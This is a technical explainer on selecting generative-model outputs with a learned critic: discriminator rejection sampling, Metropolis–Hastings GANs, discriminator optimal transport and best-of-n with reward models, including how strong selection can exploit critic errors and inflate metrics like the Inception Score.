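# Discriminator rejection sampling and best-of-n sampling: how selection by a learned critic works and when it exploits the critic

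## Generators, critics and selection after training

A generative model produces outputs, such as images or passages of text, by drawing from a probability distribution it learned from examples. Developers who want better outputs can train the model further, which changes the distribution. They can also leave the model unchanged, draw more outputs than they need, score them with another learned model, and keep only some of them. Image researchers took up this kind of selection in 2018 and language-model researchers in 2020.

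The critic is the model that scores outputs, and the base distribution is the generator's distribution of outputs before selection. Selection can only change how often those outputs appear, so if the generator almost never produces a photorealistic image of a dog or a correct proof, the critic will rarely have one to select. Coverage is the probability that the base distribution gives to good outputs.

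### Discriminators

The image critics come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator G takes a latent input z, a list of random numbers from a simple fixed distribution, and turns it into an image G(z); a fresh z gives a fresh image, and the images together follow a distribution p_g. The discriminator D looks at an image x and outputs the probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. Training alternates between the two networks, which pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

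V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The left-hand average is over real images, and the right-hand one is over latent inputs. The discriminator's updates raise V by making its classifications more accurate, and the generator's updates lower V by producing fakes that the discriminator classifies as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They prove that, with unlimited capacity and ideal training, p_g ends up equal to the distribution of real images and D equals 1/2 everywhere, so the discriminator does no better than chance.

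Actual training stops well short of that point. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) observe in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* that trained GANs do not reproduce their target distribution and trained discriminators do not output 1/2 everywhere. The discriminator therefore still holds information about where the generator goes wrong, and an ideal one would give the exact ratio between an image's probability under the real data and its probability under p_g. This ratio is useful because a GAN provides no formula for p_g, so one can draw any number of images from it but cannot compute how probable each one was.

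### Reward models

An open-ended request to a language model has no single right answer, so the makers of language-model critics ask people to compare. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model is a network, usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, which learns from many such choices to give better responses higher scores. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training language models with human feedback, derives the standard recipe from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

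P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Training adjusts the network to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the annotators' choices. The loss is small when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 imply that A wins about 88% of the time, and so do scores of 103 and 101, so the data don't determine where zero lies. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the zero can even shift between prompts, and a score of 3 on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean a better response than a score of 1 on another. A discriminator's output does have a fixed reference point, since 1/2 means "as likely real as generated", but for a reward model someone has to choose one. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao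 and colleagues (2023) pick one response at random as a baseline, set its reward to 0, and score every other response by the log-odds that it would beat the baseline.

Reward models also make many mistakes. The 11-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained agreed with the human choice on 73% of held-out pairs of summaries and 70% of pairs of assistant replies, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement among annotators, but some is the model's own error, and both affect which output a selection rule picks.

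### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is an old statistical method for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. It needs a base distribution p that one can sample, a target distribution q, and the density ratio q(x)/p(x), which is how many times as likely an output x is under the target as under the base.

1. Find a bound M such that q(x) ≤ M·p(x) for every possible output x. The smallest such M is the largest density ratio.
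2. Draw an output x from the base distribution.
3. Compute its acceptance probability, q(x) / (M·p(x)), which the choice of M keeps between 0 and 1.
4. Draw a random number uniformly between 0 and 1. Keep x if the number falls below the acceptance probability, and discard x otherwise.
5. Repeat from step 2 until enough outputs have accumulated.

The kept outputs follow q exactly. For example, suppose a generator makes sharp and blurry images equally often, and 80% of the images in the target distribution are sharp. The density ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for sharp images and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for blurry ones, so M = 1.6. The procedure keeps every sharp image and a quarter of the blurry ones. Out of 1,000 draws, it keeps 500 sharp images and 125 blurry ones, so 80% of the kept images are sharp.

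The rule kept 625 draws out of 1,000, which is 1/1.6. The mean acceptance rate is always 1/M, because averaging q(x)/(M·p(x)) over draws from p cancels p and leaves the total probability of q, which is 1, divided by M. A target that makes some outputs a thousand times more likely than the base does therefore needs a thousand draws, on average, for each one kept. If the target includes outputs that the base never produces, no finite M exists. Azadi and colleagues note that acceptance rates tend to be too low for practical use in high-dimensional problems such as images.

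Step 4 uses a random number because discarding every sample with a low density ratio would produce a distribution other than the target. In the example, it would remove every blurry image, although a fifth of the target is blurry. Azadi and colleagues make the same point with a flat base distribution and a bell-shaped target, where a fixed cut-off leaves too few draws in the tails.

### Best-of-n

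Best-of-n sampling is simpler than discriminator rejection sampling. It draws n responses to a prompt from the language model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. It uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that they have no fixed zero point. It also needs no target distribution, bound or density ratio.

Because best-of-n has no target distribution, its selection keeps getting stronger as n grows. In the example of sharp and blurry images, with a critic that always scores sharp above blurry, best-of-2 returns a sharp image 75% of the time, best-of-4 about 94%, and best-of-10 about 99.9%. Rejection sampling would still return sharp images 80% of the time however many draws it made, because the target sets the strength of selection and extra draws only yield more outputs from the same distribution.

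The term "rejection sampling" causes confusion because it has more than one meaning. Liu and colleagues point out that papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on human preferences, usually write "rejection sampling" when they mean best-of-n or its variant that keeps the top k of n responses. They trace this usage to work at Anthropic and to Meta's Llama 2, among others. Lambert also uses "rejection sampling" for keeping the best-scoring responses and then fine-tuning the model on them, and reserves "best-of-N" for the version without fine-tuning. Below, "rejection sampling" always means the five-step procedure with random acceptance.

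### How far selection moves the distribution

Comparing the two rules requires a common measure of how strongly they select. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the selected distribution q from the base distribution p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

The KL divergence is the average, over the selected outputs, of the natural logarithm of the density ratio, and is measured in nats. For the images above, with 80% sharp after selection and 50% before, KL = 0.8·ln 1.6 + 0.2·ln 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats. The divergence is zero when selection changes nothing and grows as the selected outputs become less typical of the generator. It is not symmetric, so swapping q and p in the example gives a different value, about 0.22 nats.

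The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when selection makes one output far more likely. If selection raises the probability of one rare output from one in a million to one in a hundred and leaves the relative odds of all other outputs unchanged, the density ratio for that output is 10,000, but the KL divergence is below 0.1 nats. If the critic badly overrates that output, the ratio is more informative than the KL divergence. Selection pressure therefore has two measures, the KL divergence and the largest density ratio. For best-of-n, a short formula that depends only on n gives an upper bound on the KL divergence.

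### Proxy reward and true reward

A critic's score is a proxy reward. It is meant to predict the true reward, such as how realistic an image looks or how useful people find an answer. Nobody can measure the true reward of every candidate directly, so experimenters often use a separate, more trusted "gold" reward model in its place.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A critic's score may therefore track quality well across ordinary outputs but badly among outputs selected for their high scores.

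Each score can be treated as the output's true quality plus an error. The highest scorer in a large batch is likely to be better than average, but also to have an error in its favour. Strong selection still finds good outputs when the errors are small and even, but if a few outputs have very large errors, a long enough search will find those outputs. Overoptimization occurs when true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising.

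### Inception Score and FID

Image researchers need a stand-in for true quality too. The two that early GAN researchers relied on both use a learned network themselves: Inception, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed the Inception Score. Inception assigns each generated image x a set of class probabilities p(y|x), and averaging these over all images gives p(y). The score is

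IS = exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]).

The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images spread over many classes. If the classifier is certain about every image and the images fall evenly into ten classes, the generator scores 10. Scores range from 1 to 1,000, and higher is better.

The Inception Score never looks at real images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to repair this. They pass the training images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception and record the activity of a late layer, 2,048 numbers per image. They then summarise each set by its mean μ and covariance Σ, as if it followed a Gaussian distribution, and compute the distance between the two Gaussians:

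FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Here r marks real images and g generated ones, and a lower FID is better. When Heusel and colleagues added increasing noise, blur or swirls to photographs of faces, FID rose steadily, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction.

A metric computed by a learned model can be exploited in the same way as a learned critic, though mild selection on it can do some good. Salimans and colleagues asked online annotators to tell their GAN's small images from real ones, and the annotators were right 78.7% of the time. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated images by Inception Score, that figure fell to 71.4%, closer to the 50% expected from guessing. They also warned that optimising the score directly would produce adversarial examples, inputs that fool a classifier without resembling what it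 reports. In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a GAN's images to raise the Inception classifier's confidence. The resulting images scored about 900, at a time when the best published scores were around 10, but looked no more natural than before.

Editing pixels is a much stronger attack than choosing among finished images, so that result alone does not show that selection fails. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) tested selection alone in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. They discarded generated images until the counts of Inception's top-ranked classes matched those of the real data. FID fell by 8% to 11% on five datasets. On human faces it fell from 5.30 to 4.70, even though ImageNet has no face category and the matched classes were things like seat belts and bow ties. When they recomputed the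 distance with features from CLIP, which was trained on captioned images rather than ImageNet, the improvement on faces shrank to under 1%, which suggests that most of the gain was specific to Inception's features.

FID is still widely used. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) calls it the most popular metric of its kind but lists cases where it tracks human judgement poorly. According to *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026), recent protocols often replace Inception with newer feature extractors such as DINOv2, which matches human judgement better but is also a learned network. Gains in either score after selection are therefore weaker evidence than they look, especially when the critic and the metric miss the same flaws.

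Anyone who uses a learned critic to select outputs after training, whether the critic is a discriminator or a reward model, has to work out when selecting harder on the critic's score stops improving the output.

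## Discriminator rejection sampling, 2018

GAN developers normally discard the discriminator after training. In October 2018 Azadi and four colleagues at UC Berkeley and Google Brain, including Ian Goodfellow, proposed keeping it. Their method, discriminator rejection sampling (DRS), runs rejection sampling on the generator's images and takes the density ratio from the discriminator. *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs* (2021) credits them with the first use of rejection sampling to improve a trained GAN.

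Azadi and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal: the generator learns from the discriminator's output, so by the end of training it should have absorbed any useful information the discriminator holds. They offer three possible reasons why it might not have. First, training adjusts the weights of two finite networks, not the distributions themselves, so the theorem that guarantees a perfect generator doesn't apply. Second, detecting a flaw may be easier for a network than producing images without it. Third, researchers may stop training too early. Turner, Hung and colleagues, who developed a related method at Uber at about the same time, lean towards the second reason in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019). They write that, in practice, the discriminator often estimates density ratios better than the generator produces convincing images.

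### From logit to acceptance probability

Suppose the generator is frozen and only the discriminator goes on learning. In the GAN objective V, a single image x contributes

p_d(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)),

where p_d is the distribution of real images. The best value of D(x) makes the derivative of this expression zero, so p_d(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), and the ideal discriminator is

D*(x) = p_d(x) / (p_d(x) + p_g(x)).

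A discriminator computes its output in two steps. The network first produces a logit L(x), which can be any real number, and the function σ then squashes it into a probability, D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−L(x))). Dividing D* by 1 − D* cancels the common denominator and leaves

p_d(x)/p_g(x) = D*(x)/(1 − D*(x)) = e^(L*(x)).

The exponential of the ideal logit L* is therefore the density ratio that rejection sampling needs, and nobody has to compute p_d or p_g separately. The bound M is the largest such ratio, e^(L_max), where L_max is the highest logit of any image the generator can produce. The acceptance probability p_d(x)/(M·p_g(x)) becomes

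a(x) = e^(L(x) − L_max).

In the earlier example, where half the generated images and 80% of the target images are sharp, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.62 for a sharp image and 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 for a blurry one. The logits are 0.47 and −0.92. A sharp image has the maximum logit, so it always passes. A blurry one passes with probability e^(−0.92 − 0.47) = 0.25, as before.

The formula uses only the difference between two logits, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. Doubling every logit would keep the images in the same order but square every density ratio, so blurry images would pass only one time in sixteen and 94% of the kept images would be sharp. DRS therefore needs accurate differences between logits, whereas best-of-n, a stricter rule, uses only their order.

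### Five failed assumptions

If the discriminator is ideal, M is known, and the generator can produce every image that occurs in the real distribution, the kept images follow that distribution exactly. Azadi and colleagues list five ways this can fail.

Training searches over network weights, not over all possible functions, so it never reaches D*. On a large image dataset, the real and generated distributions also hardly overlap. Nearly every generated image has some flaw that no photograph has, so its true density ratio is zero and an exact method would reject it. The number of real images is finite, so a discriminator trained to the limit could memorise them and classify everything else as fake.

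Azadi and colleagues conclude from these problems that D* isn't worth having. They speculate that an ordinary regularised network, trained for a limited time, ends up further from D* but less overfitted to the photographs it saw. They also suppose that such a network separates good fakes from bad ones even where both have zero probability under the real data. They say their best argument for the approximation is that it seems to work. If they are right, though, the exponential of the logit no longer estimates the density ratio, which would be zero for both fakes. It is closer to a realism score, so rejection sampling with it is not guaranteed to recover the real distribution.

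To bring the discriminator closer to optimal, discriminator rejection sampling (DRS) keeps training it after the generator has stopped. Ding, Wang and Welch (2019), in *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks*, say this extra training uses held-out real images and an equal number of fakes, and stops before the discriminator overfits. They object that DRS still relies heavily on a near-optimal discriminator, which GAN training can't guarantee, and that the formula for the optimal discriminator, D*, doesn't hold for GANs with other loss functions. They replace the discriminator with a separate network that estimates the density ratio from image features, and report substantially better results than DRS.

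The fourth problem is finding M, since nobody can check every image a generator might produce. DRS draws 10,000 samples before it starts and uses their highest logit as L_max. If a later sample has a higher logit, DRS raises L_max to that value. Samples processed before an increase had slightly too high a chance of being accepted, but Azadi and colleagues found that increases were rare and small.

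The fifth problem is that rejection sampling accepts few samples in high dimensions. The acceptance probability falls exponentially with the gap between an image's logit and the maximum, so an image with a gap of 10 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being accepted. When Azadi and colleagues computed acceptance probabilities for 20,000 generated samples, 98.9% were below 1 in 10,000.

### The shift γ

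To raise these rates, Azadi and colleagues rewrote the acceptance probability a(x) as σ(F(x)), with

F(x) = L(x) − L_max − log(1 − e^(L(x) − L_max)),

and then subtracted a constant γ, so that the probability of keeping x is σ(F(x) − γ). (A tiny extra constant inside the logarithm prevents a logarithm of zero at the top-scoring sample.) F is the logarithm of the odds a/(1 − a), so subtracting γ multiplies every sample's odds of passing by e^(−γ). A very negative γ accepts everything and a very positive one rejects everything.

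The complete algorithm, for a trained generator and discriminator, runs as follows.

1. Continue training the discriminator, with early stopping.
2. Draw 10,000 samples and record the highest logit as L_max.
3. Draw a new sample x and compute its logit, raising L_max if the logit exceeds it.
4. Compute F(x) and subtract γ.
5. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and keep x if the number is at most σ(F(x) − γ).
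6. Repeat from step 3 until enough samples have accumulated.

With any nonzero γ, this is no longer exact rejection sampling. For example, a γ of −9.2 multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 10,000, so three images with original acceptance probabilities of one in a million, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred now pass with probabilities of about 1%, 50% and 99%. The exact method would keep the last image 100 times as often as the middle one, but the shifted method keeps it only twice as often. The gap between the first two images shrinks less, from a factor of 100 to about 50. The shift therefore roughly preserves the density ratios among low-scoring images and flattens them among high-scoring ones. Turner and colleagues' main objection to DRS is that, with γ, it samples from the wrong distribution even when the discriminator is perfect.

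In the experiments, Azadi and colleagues reset γ for each batch of samples to a high percentile of the batch's F values, so an image at that percentile has an even chance of passing. For images far below the maximum logit, the logarithm in F is close to zero and L_max cancels against the L_max inside γ. Their acceptance probability is approximately r/(r + r_γ), where r is the image's estimated density ratio and r_γ is the ratio at the chosen percentile. The estimate of M therefore hardly matters, and the percentile sets the strength of selection.

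The flattening has a drawback and a benefit. Turner and colleagues illustrate the drawback with data made of four bell-shaped clusters on a line and a generator that leaves one of them out, apart from a few stray draws in its tail. The cluster stays missing when rejection sampling uses γ. Without γ, rejection sampling rebuilds most of the cluster by keeping those few draws and discarding nearly everything else, though this takes a great many draws.

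The acceptance rate limits how much damage a critic's error can do. A sample's acceptance probability is at most 1, so if the overall acceptance rate is 1/K, no output can become more than K times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For example, keeping one image in five can make a badly overrated image at most five times as common, however high its logit. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove the converse in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*: every distribution within that limit can be reached with an acceptance rate of at least 1/K.

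Verine and colleagues also worked out which rule makes the best use of a fixed budget of K draws per kept sample. Their answer is to multiply all the exact acceptance probabilities by the same constant, cap them at 1, and choose the constant so that the average acceptance rate comes to 1/K:

a(x) = min(c·r(x)/M, 1).

They prove that, for a finite set of possible outputs and correct density ratios, this rule brings the kept distribution as close as possible to the real one under any f-divergence, a family of distance measures that includes the KL divergence. The rule has nearly the same shape as the shifted rule, proportional at the bottom and flat at the top, but it has a sharp corner where DRS bends gradually. The heuristic choice of γ turned out to be close to optimal.

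### Twenty-five Gaussians

The first test used a target distribution simple enough to check the kept samples against. The real data were points in a plane, grouped in 25 tight, round Gaussian clusters on a five-by-five grid, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Azadi and colleagues trained five small GANs on these points and drew 10,000 samples from each, with and without DRS. They called a sample high-quality if it lay within four standard deviations of the nearest cluster's centre, and counted a cluster, or mode, as recovered if it had at least one high-quality sample.

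DRS raised the share of high-quality samples from 70% to 90% on average, while the number of recovered modes stayed at 24.8 of 25. The standard deviation of the high-quality samples fell from 0.11 to 0.10, which was still twice that of the real points.

A later test supports the 20-point gain in quality. When Verine and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own GAN and measures, DRS raised the share of good samples from 55.8% to 89.9% and lost no modes. It needed about 6,400 draws to keep 2,500 samples. Their optimal rule reached 92.5% with slightly fewer draws.

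The finding about modes is weaker, because a mode counts as recovered if just one good sample in 10,000 lands in it. Turner and colleagues instead measured how evenly the samples spread over the 25 clusters. In their runs, the GAN produced too few points in some clusters along the bottom row. DRS removed some of the stray points between clusters but didn't fill in the sparse clusters, and it brought no further gains in evenness after the first 30 of 150 passes through the training data.

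No acceptance rule can supply a cluster that the generator never produces. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) criticizes DRS for this limitation and for wasting many samples, and proposes editing images instead of discarding them. Another option is to train the generator to account for the later rejection step, so that it spreads its output more widely and rejection removes the excess. Verine and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with a budget of two draws per kept image. Compared with ordinary training on the same loss, FID after rejection improved from 6.33 to 5.42. Recall, which measures how much of the real data's variety the generated images cover, fell slightly from 61.0% to 60.3%, so the gain on faces did not come from wider coverage.

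### Hard thresholds and lost modes

DRS adds extra discriminator training and random acceptance to the cruder method of rejecting every sample that scores below a fixed threshold. Azadi and colleagues tested the two additions separately on the 25 clusters. They compared random acceptance with the fixed threshold, each with and without the extra training. They set the thresholds to match the acceptance rates of the random rule, so the two rules discard the same number of samples and differ only in which ones.

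| Scheme | Modes hit | Within 1 s.d. | Within 2 s.d. | Within 3 s.d. | Within 4 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 25 | 39.3% | 86.6% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| GAN, no selection | 25 | 27.3% | 53.1% | 66.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard threshold, no further training | 4 | 38.5% | 92.6% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Hard threshold, further training | 20 | 34.8% | 70.2% | 83.6% | 89.3% |
| Random acceptance, no further training | 25 | 31.5% | 60.2% | 73.6% | 81.2% |
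| Random acceptance, further training (DRS) | 25 | 35.3% | 65.8% | 81.8% | 89.8% |

The hard threshold on the discriminator, without further training, produced the highest share of good samples of any scheme, 99.8%, but they all fell in 4 of the 25 clusters. More of its samples than real points were within two standard deviations of a centre (92.6% against 86.6%) and within three (99.4% against 98.9%). Choosing a scheme by sample quality alone would therefore have favoured this one, despite the 21 missing clusters.

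Random acceptance kept all 25 clusters with the same discriminator and acceptance rate. This is probably because the unconverged discriminator scored some whole clusters higher than others. A threshold that falls between two clusters' scores removes the lower-scoring cluster entirely, however small the difference, while random acceptance only makes it rarer. For any given acceptance rate, the hard threshold yields the highest average critic score because it keeps exactly the top-scoring fraction, but here it also turned the critic's errors into missing clusters.

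Even under the hard threshold, further training of the critic recovered 16 of the 21 lost clusters. Azadi and colleagues write that the hard threshold with further training and random acceptance without it gave the same number of good samples, but their table gives 89.3% for the threshold and 81.2% for random acceptance. That difference would make further training matter more for sample quality than their text implies. The full method and the hard threshold with further training perform almost equally at four standard deviations, and the threshold is ahead at two and three. On this evidence, random acceptance protects coverage and further training improves quality. The experiment covers one toy distribution, and the published figures have no error bars.

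### ImageNet

For real images, Azadi and colleagues used the Self-Attention GAN (SAGAN), then the strongest published generator of ImageNet pictures from a requested category. Their method needs a density ratio, but SAGAN trains its discriminator with a hinge loss, under which the ideal output is not one. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Self-Diagnosing GAN* that an ideal hinge discriminator outputs 1 for images more likely under the real data than under the generated data and −1 for images less likely, without showing how large the difference is. Azadi and colleagues therefore added one layer to the finished discriminator and trained it as an ordinary real-or-fake classifier, on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 from ImageNet.

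"Discriminator Rejection Sampling" also uses a stronger baseline, SAGAN trained further at a thousandth of its usual learning rate. It draws four sets of 50,000 images from each generator, with γ set at the 80th percentile. The table shows the averages.

| Generator | Selection | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAN | none | 52.34 | 18.21 |
| SAGAN | DRS | 61.44 | 17.14 |
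| SAGAN, trained further | none | 62.36 | 14.79 |
| SAGAN, trained further | DRS | 76.08 | 13.57 |

Azadi and colleagues report the last FID as 13.57 in the results table but 13.75 in the abstract, presumably because two digits were swapped in one of them. The discrepancy matters little, since the improvement over 14.79 is 8% with the first figure and 7% with the second.

Selection improved the Inception Score more than it improved FID. DRS raised the stronger generator's Inception Score by 22% but lowered its FID by less than 10%. The accepted images were more recognisable to the Inception classifier than the rejected ones, which is what the Inception Score rewards. On the original SAGAN, further training and selection each raised the Inception Score by about 10 points, but further training cut FID by 3.4 and selection by only 1.1. So the generator had failed to learn some things because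 training stopped too early, as Azadi and colleagues had suspected. DRS still helped after the extra training, so early stopping explained only part of what the generator had failed to learn.

Azadi and colleagues judged the images by eye, without independent raters. From 50,000 images, they displayed the 100 with the highest acceptance probabilities beside the 100 with the lowest, and found the first group considerably better. They also picked a realistic and an unrealistic image of the same category and moved from the first image's latent input to the second's in ten equal steps. The acceptance probability mostly fell along the way, although nothing in the training requires a steady decline. Finally, they looked up the nearest training photographs for a few realistic samples, to check that the discriminator wasn't simply giving high scores to copies of training photographs.

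The gain on other generators varied with the dataset. Lee and colleagues applied DRS to a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and FID fell from 26.90 to 24.54. On CelebA it fell only from 7.12 to 7.04. Precision on CelebA, the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, stayed at 0.68, while recall stayed at 0.44 on one GAN and rose from 0.44 to 0.45 on another. These CelebA results don't support their argument that rejecting samples improves quality but reduces diversity.

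### Harder rejection and surviving errors

Azadi and colleagues also varied the strength of selection on ImageNet by raising γ from the lowest F value, where every image passed, to the 90th percentile, where 14% did. The Inception Score rose as the acceptance rate fell, then levelled off.

A similar plateau appeared when Verine and colleagues applied their capped rule to a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise. The critic was a discriminator trained for that model. FID on CIFAR-10 was 1.97 with no selection. Rejecting half the images improved it to 1.58, and rejecting three quarters improved it only to 1.57.

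Neither experiment shows overoptimization, but both applied little selection pressure. At a 14% acceptance rate, no image can become more than about seven times as likely as before, so the KL divergence stays below 2 nats. The Inception Score is also poor at detecting a decline, since it can rise while images get no better.

The critic seemed to make errors even at these strengths. Azadi and colleagues plotted each image's acceptance probability against Inception's confidence in the image's most likely category. Inception easily recognised most images with a high acceptance probability, but it could not place a small group of them in any of its 1,000 categories. Azadi and colleagues suggest that the imperfect discriminator may be to blame, and expect a better one to raise the Inception Score further. The plot alone can't show whether the discriminator was at fault, because Inception may also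 fail to recognise a realistic picture. If the discriminator was at fault, stricter rejection would not remove these images. They would make up a growing share of what is kept, because their logits are high.

### Azadi and colleagues' open questions

Azadi and colleagues end with three questions, including whether rejection sampling would help other generators. They suggest trying it on variational autoencoders, which tend to spread probability too widely. The diffusion result above is a partial answer, since it shows that the method doesn't depend on a GAN.

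Another question is whether a person could be the critic. "Discriminator Rejection Sampling" describes one ideal case in which a human decides which images to keep, and it calls for better stand-ins for human vision. At an acceptance rate of 14%, a person would have to judge about 357,000 images to fill a test set of 50,000, so a learned stand-in is hard to avoid. Reward models now stand in for human judges of text.

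Azadi and colleagues offered no theorem on how good the selected samples are when developers can't obtain D* but can train a critic whose divergence from it is bounded. Bounds of this kind for language models came only in 2025. Turner and colleagues' tests of DRS suggest that the critic's error can matter as much as the selection rule. On CelebA, DRS with the discriminator's raw probabilities raised the Inception Score from 2.33 to 2.51. Correcting those probabilities against held-out real and generated images raised it further to 2.87, so the correction added twice as much as the uncorrected selection had.

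## Markov chains, latent-space search and critics for text, 2018 to 2021

DRS needs an estimate of the bound M, and also the shift γ, because exact rejection would accept almost nothing. Between 2018 and 2020, other researchers found ways to use a GAN's discriminator without M or γ. Some compared generated images with one another in a long chain. Others followed the discriminator's gradient towards better latent inputs, so they didn't have to discard samples, but they were also searching harder for high scores. Gradients of this kind don't exist for text, so researchers working on text had to choose among finished drafts.

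### The Metropolis–Hastings GAN

Turner and colleagues replace rejection sampling with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard Markov chain Monte Carlo method. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which each item depends only on the one before it. In the Metropolis–Hastings GAN (MH-GAN), the items are images. The chain has a current image x, the generator proposes a new image x′, and x′ replaces x with probability

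a(x → x′) = min(1, r(x′)/r(x)) = min(1, e^(L(x′) − L(x))),

where r is the estimated density ratio and L the logit. A proposal with a higher logit than the current image always replaces it. A proposal with a lower logit sometimes does, with a probability that falls exponentially as the gap grows. The bound M would divide both density ratios, so it cancels and nobody has to estimate it.

In the earlier example, sharp images have a logit of 0.47 and blurry ones −0.92, and the generator proposes each kind half the time. A chain at a sharp image moves to a blurry one with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and a chain at a blurry image moves to a sharp one with probability 1/2. If 80% of a large set of chains are at sharp images, 10% of all chains switch in each direction at every step, so the proportions stay at the target of 80 and 20. Chains that start from ordinary generator draws, half of them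 sharp, reach 69% sharp after one step and 79.8% after five.

Turner and colleagues run a separate chain for every image they want.

1. Start the chain at a randomly chosen real image.
2. Draw a proposal from the generator and apply the acceptance rule.
3. Repeat step 2 for K steps, usually 640, and output the current image.
4. If the chain has rejected every proposal, so that the current image is still the real one, start again from a generated image.

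Starting the chain from a real image removes the need for a warm-up period, because real images already follow the target distribution and, with an ideal discriminator, every later step preserves it. Turner and colleagues concede that the restart in step 4 could bias the result slightly, but restarts are rare with 640 steps.

Each output is one of about 640 draws, so the chain can make an image at most about 640 times as likely as it was under the generator, and the KL divergence stays below about 6.5 nats. The chain can therefore select much more strictly than DRS did on ImageNet, where the strictest setting allowed a factor of about seven. It differs from best-of-640 because additional steps bring the chain closer to a fixed target instead of continuing to raise the score.

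Like DRS, the chain relies on accurate differences between logits, so Turner and colleagues checked whether the discriminator's probabilities were accurate. On held-out images, with y = 1 for a real image and y = 0 for a generated one, they computed

Z = Σ(y − D(x)) / √(Σ D(x)(1 − D(x))).

If the discriminator's probabilities were accurate, Z would follow a standard normal distribution. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, Z ranged from −78 to 49 over the first 60 passes through the data, whereas chance alone would keep it within about 3.4 of zero. Fitting a curve from the discriminator's score to the probability of being real, a correction that was also applied to DRS, brought Z to between −2.9 and 3.6. This calibration corrects the distances between scores but not their order, so an image that the discriminator ranks too high is still ranked too high afterwards.

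On CIFAR-10, the calibrated chain raised a small GAN's Inception Score from 2.88 to 3.38, while DRS with the same calibration reached 3.07. Most of the gain came in the first 100 steps, but the score kept rising until about step 400. On the 25 Gaussians, the chain's samples were about a fifth as far from a uniform spread over the clusters as those from DRS. The chain also filled in the clusters that DRS had left sparse.

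Turner and colleagues also had five people label 16 face images from each method as warped or acceptable, with all methods selecting from the same sequence of generated images. In five cases the unselected image was warped and the MH-GAN's was not, and the reverse never happened. In the comparison with DRS, only the DRS image was warped in seven cases, and only the MH-GAN's in one. Both differences are statistically significant at the 5% level, but 16 images are too few to estimate how often the critic accepts a warped one.

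The original results included Inception Scores but not FID. Tanaka (2019), in *Discriminator optimal transport*, reran the method on five GANs and two datasets and measured both. The Inception Score rose in eight of the ten cases, but FID got worse in four. In the worst of these, on CIFAR-10, the Inception Score rose from 6.50 to 7.23 while FID went from 27.93 to 36.14. Tanaka calibrated on only 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images, which may explain part of this, but the result still makes the original Inception Scores less convincing on their own.

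*Metropolis-Hastings view on variational inference and adversarial training* (2018) applies the same kind of acceptance test as the MH-GAN, which appeared a month later, and reports gains on all four generators it tested, including BigGAN, then a new large-scale image generator. To obtain a density ratio from BigGAN's discriminator, the researchers reset its last layer and trained that layer as a real-or-fake classifier.

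### Discriminator optimal transport

Markov chain sampling still discards most of the generator's draws. Tanaka's alternative, discriminator optimal transport (DOT), changes a single generated image until the discriminator scores it higher.

The idea comes from the theory of optimal transport, which studies the cheapest way to move probability from one distribution to another when cost grows with distance. The lowest possible average distance is the Wasserstein distance. A classical theorem gives a second way to compute it: among all functions whose slope is nowhere above 1, find the one with the largest gap between its average on the first distribution and its average on the second. Training a discriminator to score real images above generated ones is a similar task. Tanaka proves that several common GAN objectives are lower bounds on this gap, up to a scale factor, and so treats the trained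 discriminator as an approximate solution. Given the ideal function D*, under some further assumptions, the best destination for a generated point y is

T(y) = argmin over x of { ‖x − y‖ − D*(x) }.

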